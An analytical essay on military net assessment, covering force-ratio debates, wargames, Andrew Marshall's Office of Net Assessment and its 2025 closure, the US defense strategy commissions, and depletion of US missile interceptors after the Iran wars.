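The dispute over past battles was partly about data. Epstein had listed nine battles in which attackers broke through with less than a 3:1 advantage. Mearsheimer replied that some of the figures were wrong and that Epstein had ignored surprise and the quality of the troops. Using a Dupuy formula that adjusts for such factors, he found that the attacker had an advantage of more than 3:1 in seven of the battles and close to 3:1 in the other two. Better archives could in principle settle how many soldiers fought in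 each battle.

The nine cases could not settle whether it was fair to adjust weapon scores for troop skill, which is a question about standards of proof. Mearsheimer thought that unadjusted scores were suitable for Europe because NATO and Pact troops were about equally skilled, but that scores in other cases needed adjusting. Epstein objected that Mearsheimer gave no instructions for doing so. Without instructions fixed in advance, an analyst can always decide after a battle that a small army that won was really a strong one, and then no battle could count against the rule. Kupchan concluded that the cases did not clearly refute the rule, but that Mearsheimer's defence conceded that weapon scores alone were not enough.

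Cohen's objection about warning concerned the scenario, so both sides could have used the same tank figures and still disagreed about it. White (2017), in *Mearsheimer's Folly*, sides with the critics and compares Mearsheimer's assumptions with official estimates that NATO might get a week's warning or only 48 hours. Short warning is a serious problem for the optimists because a division still in Texas when the attack began could not defend Hamburg. But a Soviet commander who attacked without mobilising would also start with fewer divisions, so short warning would not necessarily give the attacker a better force ratio.

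The optimists and pessimists also disagreed about who had the burden of proof. In *An Unfavorable Situation*, a pessimistic RAND assessment, Thomson (1988) complained that people often said the balance was better than others thought, which he considered an empty claim without analysis. Cohen's supporters could reply that a government should not risk an alliance on a favourable model. Neither position is unreasonable, because NATO risked losing a war if it was too weak, and wasting money or relying unnecessarily on nuclear weapons if it was stronger than it thought.

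No Soviet invasion tested the forecasts. The National Interest's *Don't Worship at the Altar of Andrew Marshall* suggests that the quick American victory over Iraq in 1991 better fits the optimists' expectations. That victory is weak evidence, since the United States had months to assemble its forces and Iraq was much weaker than the Soviet Union.

### What wargames add

In the models of the 1980s, the user decided beforehand what each side was trying to do. In a wargame, people make those decisions during play and may misread the other side's moves. Suppose the Blue team plans to mobilise as soon as Red does. The Red team begins with a military exercise and offers talks to one of Blue's allies, which then refuses to let Blue's reinforcements land. Blue's plan has failed before any fighting, for a reason that force ratios do not measure. One game is enough to show that such a sequence is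 possible and worth investigating.

A few war games cannot show how likely an outcome is. If Red had an even chance of winning each game, it would still win at least three out of four 31% of the time (5 cases in 16), so a 3–1 result is poor evidence that Red has the advantage. Games are also not independent draws from the range of possible wars. The same players learn from earlier rounds, organisers often choose scenarios because they are interesting, and officers playing Soviet generals may not think like them. Running a thousand games with the same rules would give a good estimate of how often Red wins the game, but a war might still go differently.

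War games also use rules taken from the combat models they are supposed to correct. Under the US Army's 1958 manual for running manoeuvres, umpires were to assess casualties in inverse proportion to combat power, so a force with a 5:1 advantage would suffer about a fifth of its opponent's losses. If the umpires use a bad rule, the result will be misleading even if the players make clever decisions.

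Paul Davis of RAND tried to combine the two approaches in *The Role of Uncertainty in Assessing the NATO-Pact Central-Region Balance*, a 1988 paper for a study group that Congress had created. He favoured running analytic war games across many scenarios, and warned against methods that hide tactics and human factors. Varying the scenarios shows which assumptions a conclusion depends on, but it gives a probability of victory only if someone can estimate how likely each scenario is.

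### Checking a model and checking a judgement

Epstein's critics could find mistakes because he had published his equations. Douglas Karo of MIT reran them for a war between American and Soviet forces in the Persian Gulf. Changing some of the estimates of force size or effectiveness by about 5% turned several American victories into Soviet ones. When Epstein himself lowered the threshold for retreat from 5% daily losses to 3%, the winners stayed the same but the front moved by up to 300 kilometres. The inputs were not accurate enough to support the precise recommendation he had drawn from the model, which was that five American divisions and six wings of aircraft would be adequate for the Gulf, in place of a planned force of up to seven divisions and ten wings.

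The considered judgement Cohen recommended can include alliance politics, surprise and the quality of generals, any of which may decide a war. But nobody can change one of Cohen's assumptions by 5% and check whether the conclusion still holds. The National Interest calls the approach "Delphic", after the ancient Greek oracle.

Kupchan concluded that no one could use either simple ratios or elaborate models to determine definitively what forces a country needed. He thought the uncertainty might be useful, because a Soviet leader unsure of winning would hesitate to attack. He acknowledged that this deterrent might fail in a crisis. Japan's leaders doubted that they could win a long war against the United States, but they attacked in 1941 because they found the alternative intolerable.

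An open model can also help readers see what it omits. Epstein stated that his Gulf plan needed every American C-5 transport aircraft. Kupchan then asked what would happen if a war in Europe also needed them, and worked through a case in which the Gulf lost three-quarters of its air and sea transport. He assumed that the initial American force would shrink by at least as much. On that assumption, the United States could have had all the divisions it needed for the Gulf but been able to send no more than a quarter of them in time.

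## The office's record, its critics and its closure

Karo could rerun Epstein's equations with different numbers, but nobody could do that with a judgement Marshall had written for a single secretary of defense. The alternative is to compare Marshall's judgements with what happened afterwards. His admirers credit him above all with three forecasts: that the Soviet economy was weaker than Washington believed, that precision weapons would change warfare, and that China would become America's main military rival. All three sound right today, but Marshall often wrote more cautiously than his reputation suggests, and some of what he wrote supported the opposite conclusion.

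### Three forecasts and what happened

Andrew Krepinevich and Barry Watts, former members of Marshall's staff, published a biography of him, *The Last Warrior*, in 2015. They wrote that his pursuit of an accurate figure for the Soviet defence burden "may well represent his most important contribution" to American strategy in the last decade of the Cold War. Michael Desch, a political scientist at the University of Notre Dame, quotes the passage in a long, hostile review in *The National Interest*.

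Marshall claimed that the military took a larger share of Soviet output than the CIA thought. This was an estimate of the present, and although it implied that the Soviet Union would find it hard to keep up, it did not forecast collapse. In a 1972 RAND report, Marshall wrote that the arms competition with the Soviet Union would be "prolonged—indeed, for planning purposes, endless", but it ended within twenty years. A planner may have good reason to assume a contest has no end date, to avoid relaxing too early, but that assumption can't count as foresight about 1991. Even the estimate of the military burden is hard to judge, because the figures that came out of Moscow after 1989 range from about a tenth of output to a quarter.

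The forecast about precision weapons has a clearer date. In a memorandum for the record of 2 May 1994, the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *RMA Update* (1994), Marshall described the "hypothesis" that a revolution in military affairs (RMA) would take place in "the next two or three decades", a window ending between 2014 and 2024. He acknowledged that the ideas then circulating about how war might change came almost entirely from Russian writings. Russian authors emphasised long-range strike, information warfare and the "reconnaissance strike complex", a network that connects sensors to weapons so that an army can hit a target soon after finding it.

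Much of this came about. Most of the bombs that American aircraft dropped in the 1991 Gulf War were unguided, but most of those dropped in the 2003 invasion of Iraq were guided. In Ukraine since 2022, both armies have used drones to find targets and guided weapons to hit them far behind the front, but they have also fought from trenches and fired enormous numbers of ordinary artillery shells. The war therefore offers evidence both for and against a revolution in warfare.

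Marshall's memorandum offers little help in deciding. He thought a revolution depended on "the character of the change" and on how much military capability improved, not on the speed of change. He set no threshold for either, and he complained that nobody had "a vision of the end state". He also thought that if information became the decisive element in war, its specialists would have to reach the highest ranks. He expected this to be harder for them than it had been for aviators or submariners, because they had always served in supporting roles. The United States created Cyber Command in 2010 and put a four-star officer in charge, which shows that such a rise is possible but not that information now decides wars.

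The China forecast looks the best of the three, but its original wording is the hardest to establish. Krepinevich wrote in *Pentagon's Endangered Brain Trust* (2025) that the office's findings had anticipated China's military challenge "by several decades". Desch dates Marshall's preoccupation with China to the 1990s and early 2000s. In the May 1994 memorandum, Marshall was still trying to improve his office's analysis of "prospective competitors", which he listed among the weak areas of the 1992 assessment. He may well have had China in mind by then, but he was evidently dissatisfied with the analysis.

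Desch agrees that China is America's main strategic challenge but makes three objections to crediting Marshall with this conclusion. First, plenty of other strategists reached it without him. Second, China's strategy in the western Pacific is less a mature military revolution than the asymmetric warfare that weaker powers have always used against stronger ones. Third, Marshall's interest in China and new technology led him to overlook terrorism before September 2001.

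The first objection is strong. The second is weaker, because in 1994 Marshall warned against thinking that only a country as large and rich as the United States could cause it serious trouble, and gave Japan before the Second World War as a counterexample. The omission of terrorism counts against Marshall because his job was partly to notice dangers that busier officials neglected, although an office that looked twenty or thirty years ahead was not the government's main source of warning about an attack.

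| Subject | Wording and date | What happened | Why it is hard to mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet competition | 1972: "for planning purposes, endless" | The Soviet Union broke up in 1991 | It was a planning assumption |
| Soviet defence burden | 1970s and 1988: higher than the CIA's figure | Later evidence ranges from about 10% to 25% of output | There is no agreed true figure |
| Precision weapons | 1994: a revolution within "two or three decades" | Guided weapons and drones became common | Marshall did not describe the end state |
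| China | 1990s and early 2000s: a future "peer competitor" | China became the main American military rival | Others forecast the same, and the wording comes mostly from later accounts |

### Why nobody can compute a success rate

Measuring a success rate requires a complete list of forecasts, because people remember successes better than failures. Suppose an office makes 40 forecasts and 10 come true. Twenty years later, its former staff remember 8 of the 10 successes and 3 of the 30 failures. They would sincerely report that the office was right 8 times out of 11, or 73% of the time, when the true rate was 25%.

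Outsiders cannot correct this because so much of the office's work is secret. According to Desch, the office had produced about 25 net assessments by 2014, and the government had declassified only the one on the military-technical revolution. Eliot Cohen wrote in 2019 that many of Marshall's products were highly classified and that some "went to only one or two consumers" (quoted in The New York Times, 2025). If one of those papers was badly wrong, the few people who know about it have little reason to say so.

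Even a complete list would not show whether Marshall had unusual foresight. To judge that, someone would need to compare his forecasts with those that the CIA, the armed services or university specialists made on the same questions at the same time. If half of all China specialists in 1995 expected a military rivalry, a correct forecast of one was not unusual. A useful warning may also prevent what it predicts. If Marshall had warned that NATO would lose a war in Central Europe, and NATO had then bought enough weapons to deter one, his forecast would look like a false alarm.

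Marshall might have objected to being judged by his forecasts. He regarded predictions as a dangerous basis for security policy, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Andy Marshall's Century* (2019). In the 1994 memorandum he instead recommended a technique from business planning, sketching several different futures and looking for a strategy that would hold up in all of them. His admirers can reasonably cite this when critics fault him for a wrong forecast, but if they do, they can't also call his correct forecasts prescient.

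Desch proposed a systematic review of the classified work, and there seems to be no good argument against one. Reviewers with security clearances could list every assessment, record the claims it tied to specific dates before checking what happened, and do the same for CIA papers on the same subjects, which would serve as a rough comparison group. The review would take time, but most of the older assessments concern the Soviet Union, which no longer exists, so they are probably much less sensitive now.

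### Who listened to Marshall

A forecast can also be right without affecting policy. Watts thought the office's influence was greatest under Harold Brown, President Carter's defense secretary, and least under Caspar Weinberger, who served President Reagan from 1981 to 1987. Brown sent the office's findings to the White House. Under Weinberger, the office stopped reporting directly to the secretary for a time, and in 1985 it reported to Fred Iklé, the under secretary for policy.

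Marshall seems to have shared Watts's opinion of Weinberger. When a colleague asked why he had missed the hanging of Weinberger's portrait at the Pentagon, he replied, "I might have gone if they were hanging Weinberger instead of his picture." The story comes from *The Last Warrior* (2015), Strategic Study India's review of the biography.

Watts's ranking fits the evidence about access better than the evidence about policy. Weinberger made competitive strategies official in 1986, and that approach owed a good deal to Marshall's 1972 paper. Marshall's idea may therefore have had its greatest official success under a secretary who had little time for him. But the initiative soon faded, so Watts may still be right about which secretary made more use of the work.

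Desch searched the memoirs of the secretaries Marshall had served for mentions of him and found two. Brown's was perfunctory. Donald Rumsfeld, who ran the Pentagon in the 1970s and again from 2001, wrote much more warmly, and in 2001 he made a point of inviting Marshall to lunch in the Pentagon dining room. Memoirs are among the few sources on Marshall's influence that did not come from his own staff, but they are a poor measure of it because former secretaries can't discuss secret papers and rarely thank the people who wrote them.

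The largest claim for Marshall's influence is that he helped to bankrupt the Soviet Union by encouraging the Pentagon to buy bombers. The Armed Forces Journal's *Yoda in the Pentagon* reports that "many credit him" with contributing to such a policy, but Marshall would not confirm the part about bombers. Any such effect was probably small, judging by the spending figures.

Marshall reported only modest progress in 1994. His office had held three-day meetings with three of the four armed services and found that they still treated new technology mainly as a way to make gradual improvements. He blamed shrinking budgets and the Pentagon's planning guidance, which kept everyone busy preparing for two regional wars in the near term. He added that information technology went into everything, as the small electric motor had, and offered no distinctive new machine like the aircraft of the 1920s around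 which an ambitious officer could build a new kind of force.

Marshall also thought that the British services failed to innovate between the world wars in part because they had so many possible tasks and no particular threat to prepare for. The Americans and Japanese, by contrast, each saw the other as the likely enemy in the Pacific and planned accordingly. If he was right, a long list of commitments can reduce future capability as well as stretch existing forces.

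He wrote that ultimately "it is the Services and the military" that would have to design and carry out the changes he wanted, and that his office could only stimulate them. Krepinevich and Watts concede that he didn't make this easier, because he "did not go out of his way to allay mistrust" among other officials.

Marshall was proudest of the network of scholars he had trained and paid, which he called his "major achievement". In *Casting Net Assessment*, Lieutenant Colonel John Schutte describes it as an "epistemic community", a group of experts who share an approach to knowledge. The network is evidence of the office's influence, since its members went on to senior posts in universities, think tanks and government. But most of the people who have given accounts of that influence also belong to the network. Krepinevich, Watts, Cohen and Rosen all worked in the office. Thomas Mahnken, a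 former Pentagon strategist who questioned the closure in 2025, ran the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, which had received a large part of its income from the office.

Marshall's former staff know the office's work better than anyone else, and having worked for him does not make them wrong. Their testimony is most convincing where it goes against their interest, as when his biographers admit that he was bad at winning over other officials.

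### The case against him

By the time Marshall retired, opinion about him was divided. The Diplomat's *Is the Pentagon's Andrew Marshall the Leo Strauss of Military Analysis* (2015) complained that most commentators took sides aggressively and with little nuance. It cited a headline claiming that "Yoda", as Marshall was nicknamed, had not had a new idea since the 1970s. Desch's review makes the fullest case against him.

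Desch mainly accuses Marshall of exaggerating threats. At RAND, Marshall had access to sensitive intelligence on the Soviet nuclear arsenal, from which he should have known that the "missile gap", a supposed Soviet lead in missiles in the late 1950s, was a myth. Yet he did outside work for John F. Kennedy's 1960 campaign, which emphasised the gap. He later contributed to Team B, a 1976 exercise in which outside critics of the CIA reviewed its intelligence and judged the Soviets to be far stronger than it had. He favoured preparing to fight and win a nuclear war if deterrence failed. Desch also considers him inconsistent about the Soviets, because if their bureaucracies built weapons for internal reasons, as Marshall had argued in the 1960s, the weapons were poor evidence of aggressive intentions.

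Marshall's defenders can point to cases in which he saw less danger than others did. According to his biographers, he identified weaknesses in the Warsaw Pact's conventional forces early and challenged "worst-case" estimates of the threat to NATO. He also sponsored interviews with Soviet émigrés that revealed deep ethnic divisions in the Red Army. His high estimate of the defence burden made the Soviet Union look weaker over the long run, though any excess missiles its bureaucracies bought for selfish reasons still added to its arsenal.

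Desch uses these points against Marshall, asking why he thought an endless arms competition was so urgent if he knew all this. One answer is that a rival's weak economy is what makes it worthwhile to drive up its costs. That explains the strategy, but it doesn't justify Team B or the missile gap. The critics have the stronger argument on those two, though nobody knows what Marshall told Kennedy's advisers in private.

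Desch also complains, like Laird and Moorer in the 1970s, that nobody could say what a net assessment was. He suspects that the approach lasted so long because it was "oracular and nebulous". When Rumsfeld wanted advice, Marshall told him to think of the competition with the Soviet Union as a chess game, but never suggested a move. In 1999, after nearly twenty years of studying the revolution in military affairs, Marshall wrote that there was still no analytic framework for judging the effects of information warfare and no adequate models.

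The 1999 remark was probably true, and a sympathetic reader will find it candid. But a client who has paid for almost two decades of research is entitled to ask why there was still no framework.

The same remark makes it harder to accuse Marshall of overconfidence in the revolution. Desch argues that Marshall's faith in new technology encouraged Rumsfeld's enthusiasm for high-tech warfare, and that this enthusiasm was hard to separate from the badly planned occupation of Iraq. American forces took Baghdad in three weeks and then had no good plan for governing the country.

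Marshall's own writing is more careful than this suggests. In a 1994 memorandum he called the revolution a hypothesis, expected it to take decades, and listed basic questions that nobody had really addressed, including how wars of the new kind would start and end. But he also wrote, with more confidence, that "we really are at the very beginning" of a revolution. His biographers say he had doubts about the plans for the Iraq war. It seems that Rumsfeld believed in the revolution with fewer reservations than Marshall did, and that Marshall, who rarely spoke in public, did little there to correct him.

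The office also depended on one man, Marshall, who was director for just over 41 years, about four-fifths of the time between its founding and its closure. Desch thinks he served too long. No secretary could easily tell whether an assessment reflected a method that others could use or only Marshall's judgement, and his staff were unlikely to overturn his long-held views.

The office could evidently exist without Marshall, since his successor, James Baker, ran it for almost ten years. It also changed somewhat. According to a 2015 Washington Post report cited by Breaking Defense, Baker's appointment reflected Defense Secretary Ashton Carter's desire for assessments of near-term threats as well as the traditional long-term studies. Outsiders cannot judge whether Baker's assessments were as good as Marshall's, because they remain secret.

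Desch's last main charge concerns money. During the Cold War one of the largest recipients of the office's contracts was Phillip Karber of the BDM Corporation, a private research company. By 2014 it was Krepinevich and Watts's own Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, which reportedly received almost $3 million a year from the office, about 40% of the center's budget. That gave the center an obvious reason not to offend Marshall, the office's director, while Krepinevich and Watts were writing his biography.

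The office's defenders usually reply that few people study war thirty years ahead, so the same names will keep appearing on its contracts. The New York Times noted that the office often paid for high-risk research that others in the Pentagon were unlikely to take on. This explains why the circle was small, but Marshall needed outsiders to challenge conventional thinking, and people he had trained and then funded were not well placed to question his own views.

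### The contracts

The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of the Office of Net Assessment’s Contract Administration Procedures* (2022) examines how the office bought its research after Marshall had left. It covers 92 contracts worth $35.4 million, or about $6.7 million a year, awarded between the 2016 budget year and the end of 2020. It excludes work by federally funded research centres such as those at RAND.

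The office obtained 88 of the 92 contracts through open announcements. It published a list of topics, such as future naval warfare or machine intelligence, and anyone could send in a proposal. Two or three staff members reviewed each proposal, and a board that included the director made the final choice. The winning proposal then became the basis for the contract's description of the work, which the Pentagon ordinarily writes itself.

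Open announcements give some protection against favouritism because people unknown to the office can apply. But the people who chose the winners also chose the topics and used the results. A contractor who knew the director's interests would have found it easier to write a winning proposal. The auditors checked whether officials had followed the contracting rules, not whether the choices were fair, so their report does not settle Desch's complaint.

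The auditors examined 23 contracts worth $13.5 million and found that officials had broken many of the rules. In 20 of them, the office's staff had supervised the contractor without the formal letter authorizing them to do so. One contract required access to classified material, but the contracting officer responsible for it lacked the right clearance. Files were incomplete. As a result, officials had improperly approved invoices totalling $9.8 million, and the office might not have received all the work it had paid for.

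Much of the fault lay with Washington Headquarters Services, which handles purchasing for the secretary's staff. It awarded the contracts and was supposed to appoint and check the supervisors. Its delays also put $4.6 million of the office's 2021 budget at risk of going unspent. Both organisations corrected several of the problems during the audit, and the director of net assessment accepted all three recommendations that concerned his office.

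Critics in Congress took a harsher view of the findings. In a speech on 7 February, two weeks after the audit came out, a senator argued that the missing documents left the door "wide open to fraud, theft, and improper payments" (Congressional Record, 2022). The speech described the risk fairly, but the auditors reported failures of supervision and record-keeping, not theft. A contractor may have done the work even if its invoice was improperly approved.

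The most politically charged contracts were those with Stefan Halper, an American professor who had taught at Cambridge. In 2016 he was an FBI informant and talked to advisers in Donald Trump's presidential campaign. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, questioned what the office had received for its money and whether any of it had supported Halper's contacts with the campaign. The inspector general reviewed the contracts in 2019 and found incomplete files and travel records, and limited procedures for checking that Halper had done the work. These gaps do not show that the office paid for an operation against a candidate, but they left it with too few records to answer that charge convincingly.

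Grassley was also concerned that the office was "not performing its mission for the taxpayer". On 7 February 2025 he wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth asking for information about the net assessments the office had produced since 2007 and its contracts over the previous decade.

If the office had stopped producing net assessments in 2007, that would be a more serious failing than bad paperwork, and it would cover Marshall's last seven years as well as Baker's ten. The inspector general wrote in 2022 that the office's products included highly classified net assessments that could take several years to complete, but did not say how many there were. Desch's figure of about 25 in four decades is roughly one every 20 months, so a gap of a year or two would have been normal, but an 18-year gap would not. The Pentagon could have settled the question by giving the number and dates of the assessments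 without revealing their contents.

### Closure and a partial return

Hegseth closed the office 34 days after Grassley's letter. In his memorandum of 13 March 2025, he ordered the civilian staff to move to other "mission critical positions" and the military staff to return to their services. He also told contracting officials to end all the office's contracts. Ending the contracts also affected a number of Washington think tanks that relied on the money.

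The saving was tiny by Pentagon standards. The New York Times put the cost of the office and its dozen or so staff at $10 million to $20 million a year, in a department that spent about $850 billion. Even the higher figure is roughly one dollar in every 42,500. Lubin (2025), in *Pete Hegseth shutters Pentagon office that helped military leaders plan*, reported a claimed saving of more than $20 million a year, which exceeds the newspaper's estimate of the office's entire cost.

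With so little money involved, people looked for other motives. *Eliminating the Pentagon’s think tank is a senseless mistake* (2025), an opinion piece in The Hill, called the closure "vendetta-driven". RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, argued that politics was at least part of the reason. It pointed out that the day after the order, the Pentagon's "rapid response" account on X accused the office of taking part in the "Russian collusion hoax", a reference to the investigation of links between Russia and Trump's 2016 campaign.

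The post is good evidence that people around Hegseth had the Halper affair in mind, but it does not establish that he would have kept the office otherwise. The inspector general's findings and Grassley's questions also gave him official grounds of a sort for closing it. But closure was an odd remedy for bad contracting, because it removed the organisation that commissioned the research and left in place the one that had mismanaged much of the purchasing.

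Krepinevich objected that the office had "again and again provided crucial and often contrarian analysis" for very little money. Mahnken questioned the wisdom of dismantling an office devoted to long-term competition with major powers. Both had close ties to the office, as its defenders usually do, and neither could cite secret assessments in its support. After fifty years of secrecy, the office had few successes it could show to a sceptical secretary or the public.

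The Washington Post reported on 24 October 2025 that Hegseth had restored but downgraded the office, according to the encyclopaedia entry *Office of Net Assessment*.

The office's official status in 2026 is unclear. The Department of Defense (2026) still lists the directorship as abolished, but it does so in a chapter that also covers posts that have only lost their rank. The directorship could therefore stay on the list even if the office had returned under a lower-ranking head. A head who answered to a more junior official would have less protection when an assessment annoyed one of the services, and less chance of getting the secretary to read it.

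### The British office

Britain set up its own version shortly before the American office got into trouble. In March 2021 the Ministry of Defence announced the Secretary of State's Office for Net Assessment and Challenge in its policy paper *Defence in a Competitive Age*. The new office was to compare Britain with its rivals and to test the ministry's own thinking, with methods such as war games and red teams. "Challenge" in the title refers to the second task, which Marshall's office had done more informally. The British office's first director, Rob Johnson, was a historian who had led a research centre on war at Oxford.

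When assessors have a formal duty to challenge plans, an official whose plan they criticize can't easily complain that they have overstepped their role. A director from a university may also find it easier to be blunt than a career official who needs the next promotion.

But the British office works for the defence secretary, as Marshall's did. This gives it access to secret plans and to the person who can act on its findings, but that person can also ignore or abolish it. McNamara ended the Net Evaluation Subcommittee after an unwelcome briefing, and Hegseth closed the Office of Net Assessment with only a memorandum. Auditors who answer to a legislature are safer from the minister they criticise, and they usually publish their reports.

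## Public reviews of American defence commitments against forces

The Pentagon issues a new defence strategy about every four years, and since 2010 Congress has repeatedly appointed outside experts to review it. Their reports are public and address more directly than most known net assessments whether the United States has the forces to do what it has promised.

### How many wars at once

The United States has too many allies to plan for every possible combination of wars. The Pentagon instead uses a force-sizing standard, a short list of tasks that the armed forces must be able to carry out at the same time. Planners choose a scenario for each task, estimate the forces it needs and add up the results, allowing for units that can do more than one job. The standard determines how many crises to plan for at once, so changing it can create or remove a gap between commitments and capabilities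 even when the forces stay the same.

From the Second World War until the 2010s, the United States sized its forces for two simultaneous wars, according to the final report of the Commission on the National Defense Strategy (2024). After the Cold War this meant one war in north-east Asia and one in the Middle East, both against fairly weak states. The Pentagon's 2018 strategy planned instead to defeat one major power, a much stronger enemy, while deterring "opportunistic aggression" elsewhere. The 2022 strategy kept essentially the same standard.

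Deterrence is difficult to convert into a number of ships or brigades because it depends on what the other side's leaders believe. *Providing for the Common Defense* (2018), the report of an earlier National Defense Strategy Commission, says that the commission asked Pentagon leaders what deterrence meant in practice and what it would cost, and found little agreement. Without an answer, nobody can calculate the total forces needed. The commission's 2024 report quotes a strategist who told Congress that "a force that can only wage one conflict is effectively a zero-conflict force". A president who used such a force would have little left for anything else, and so might not use it.

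The conversion is easier to follow for ships. In June 2023 the Navy said it needed 381 crewed ships. Its fleet had been below 300 every year since 2003, so it was more than 80 short. Even with steadily growing budgets, the Navy expected to have 330 ships in the mid-2030s and a peak of 377 in 2045, still four short of the requirement. But its 2022 plans had called for anything from 321 to 404 ships, so a fleet of 300 could be between 21 and 104 ships short, depending on the plan.

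### The commissions of 2018 and 2024

The leading Republicans and Democrats on the two armed services committees appointed the first commission's twelve members, according to a speech by one member, Senator Jon Kyl, in the Congressional Record's *National Defense Strategy Commission Report* (2018). The commissioners spent about a year reading classified and public documents and interviewing Pentagon leaders, allied officials and independent experts.

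The 2018 National Defense Strategy Commission supported the strategy's goals but thought the United States was "very near the point of strategic insolvency". It warned that the country might lose a war against China or Russia, and that fighting a second war at the same time could overwhelm its forces. Pentagon leaders had trouble explaining how they would defeat a major power. Several spoke of "accepting risk" in the Middle East, but they did not agree on which forces would leave. The commission mainly recommended increasing the defence budget by 3 to 5% a year above inflation.

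The second commission had eight members, started work in April 2023 and reported unanimously in July 2024. It met senior officials and allies, and RAND provided analytic support. The commission found that the situation had deteriorated and that the defence industry could not supply enough weapons for a long war. It rejected the one-war standard because China, Russia, Iran and North Korea were now helping one another, which made a war with one of them more likely to spread.

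Its replacement, the "Multiple Theater Force Construct", would have the armed forces protect the United States, lead the defence against China in the western Pacific, lead NATO's defence against Russia and help partners contain Iran, all at once and with allies contributing. The commission recommended raising national security spending towards a Cold War level of effort, and paying for it with higher taxes and changes to entitlement programmes. It also wanted the Pentagon to cancel weapons programmes that future wars would not require.

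### What the findings rest on

For its military judgements, the 2018 commission cited published studies, including RAND wargames of a Russian attack on the Baltic states. Outsiders can read these studies for themselves, but the commission's reliance on them also means that its access to secrets added less than one might expect. The report also describes five imaginary crises, such as a Chinese surprise attack on Taiwan in 2024, to explain the danger, but these are not evidence of how likely it is. Mass protests did take place in Belarus in 2020, as in one of the scenarios, but the Russian invasion and the blackouts in Cleveland and Syracuse that follow in the story did not.

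The budget figures are firmer. In 2018 dollars, defence spending fell by $208 billion, from $794 billion in 2010 to $586 billion in 2015. Excluding funding for the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, it fell by $71 billion, from $612 billion to $541 billion. About two-thirds of the decline was therefore in war funding, which would be expected to fall as the two wars wound down.

The recommended increase of 3 to 5% a year has the weakest support. The figure came from 2017 testimony by the defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, before the Pentagon had finished the strategy, and the commission itself called it "more illustrative than definitive". After five years, a budget of $100 would grow to $116 at the lower rate and $128 at the higher one. The commission did not calculate whether either rate would pay for the strategy.

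Andrew Krepinevich, the former member of Marshall's staff, served on the commission and wrote a sharp dissent. His colleagues criticised the Pentagon for failing to connect its goals to its forces, but then asked for more submarines, long-range weapons and armoured brigades, he wrote, "with little if anything in the way of analytic support". He was right that the report contains no such analysis. He listed military problems that he thought should guide planning, but admitted that ranking them would also take more analysis than the commission could do.

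The 2024 commission acknowledged the same limitation. It was "not resourced to do a comprehensive analysis" of the forces, so its new standard has no totals for brigades or aircraft. Its Cold War benchmark is also very broad, because defence took between 4.9% and 16.9% of American output in those years, compared with 3.0% in 2025. Reaching the bottom of that range would mean raising the 2025 share by nearly two-thirds, and reaching the top would mean more than quintupling it. The commission put China's military spending at up to $711 billion a year, but noted in a footnote that other estimates were lower.

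Four of the eight members had also served on the 2018 commission, so the second report is not fully independent confirmation of the first. The best evidence in either report is probably the interviews, in which a panel of experienced insiders asked the people in charge how they would win a war and did not get a clear answer. Outsiders can't check the conversations, but the commissioners had little reason to invent them.

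### Missile interceptors

Missile interceptors allow a more exact calculation. The United States helped defend Israel in a war with Iran in June 2025, and the United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Between June 2025 and September 2026, the United States used between half and two-thirds of its stock of four types of interceptor, according to an estimate by the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which analyses spending for Congress. Oliverio (2026) reports the estimate in *Iran war has cost $38 billion, depleted two-thirds of US missile interceptors*.

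The Pentagon keeps its weapons stocks secret. It also did not give the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) the information the office had requested, according to ABC News' *Iran war costs $38 billion as CBO warns of higher inflation* (2026). CBO therefore compared press reports of how many interceptors American forces had fired with the number the Pentagon had bought over the years.

Other published figures allow a rough check for one of the four types, the Terminal High Altitude Area Defense (THAAD) interceptor. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, estimated the stock before June 2025, and its *Iran War Cost Estimate Update* adds that the Pentagon has received no new interceptors since August 2023. The 2026 figure comes from officials who spoke to the press, as summarised in the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Military Operations Against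 Iran* (2026).

| THAAD interceptors | Number | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| In stock before June 2025 | 534 | CSIS estimate |
| Fired in June 2025 | more than 150 | press reports |
| Delivered since | 0 | CSIS |
| In stock in February 2026 | fewer than 384 | subtraction |
| Fired in 2026, up to August | about 200 | officials quoted in the press |
| Left in August 2026 | about 184 at most | subtraction |

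On these figures, about 66% of the original stock is gone. Park's CSIS analysis, *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories*, put the number left in July at about 250, which would mean 53% had gone. Both results fall within CBO's range, although that range covers all four types together.

Park also estimated that fewer than 1,000 Patriot interceptors were left. Officials put the number used at about 1,700, so the stock at the start of the war was probably no more than 2,700, and at least 63% of it had been used. These estimates agree well, but they draw on much of the same press reporting, so they could all be wrong in the same direction.

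CBO's estimate that replacing all the interceptors would cost $13.1 billion also fits the reported numbers. At $4 million each, 1,700 Patriots cost $6.8 billion, and 200 THAADs at $12 million each cost $2.4 billion. That leaves $3.9 billion for the 150 Standard Missiles that the Navy reportedly fired, or $26 million each. Standard Missiles cost about $28 million (the SM-3) or $4 million (the SM-6), so the figures match if nearly all of the 150 were SM-3s.

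Replacing the missiles will take much longer than finding the money. CBO expects it to take at least five years, even if production speeds up. To replace 350 THAADs and 1,700 Patriots in that time, factories would have to deliver 70 THAADs and 340 Patriots a year, on top of any they make for allies, and American forces would have to stop firing them. THAAD deliveries will not resume until about April 2027. CSIS thinks replacing either type could take three years or more, according to Defence Industry Europe's *CSIS report says rebuilding U.S. advanced weapons stockpiles after Iran war could take years*. The Payne Institute's *Iran War Supplemental* (2026) estimates three to eight years for THAAD.

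These estimates are of the time needed to restore the pre-war stock, which may not have been enough. Park (2026), in *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory*, expects the country to remain vulnerable until stocks recover and then reach the higher level that war planners want. The 2024 commission had already found that such shortages arise partly because the Pentagon officials who plan wars are not the ones who plan weapons production. A war plan lists the munitions it needs but may not include a way to make more of them quickly.

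Several other commitments depend on the same stock. The Center for American Progress (2026), a liberal think tank critical of the war, says that the Pentagon moved missile defence batteries from South Korea for the war and that American forces used munitions Ukraine needed. Gulf states need to replace their interceptors, and foreign orders compete with American ones for production capacity. The Congressional Research Service asks whether the United States can still build the "strong denial defense" in the western Pacific that its 2026 strategy calls for.

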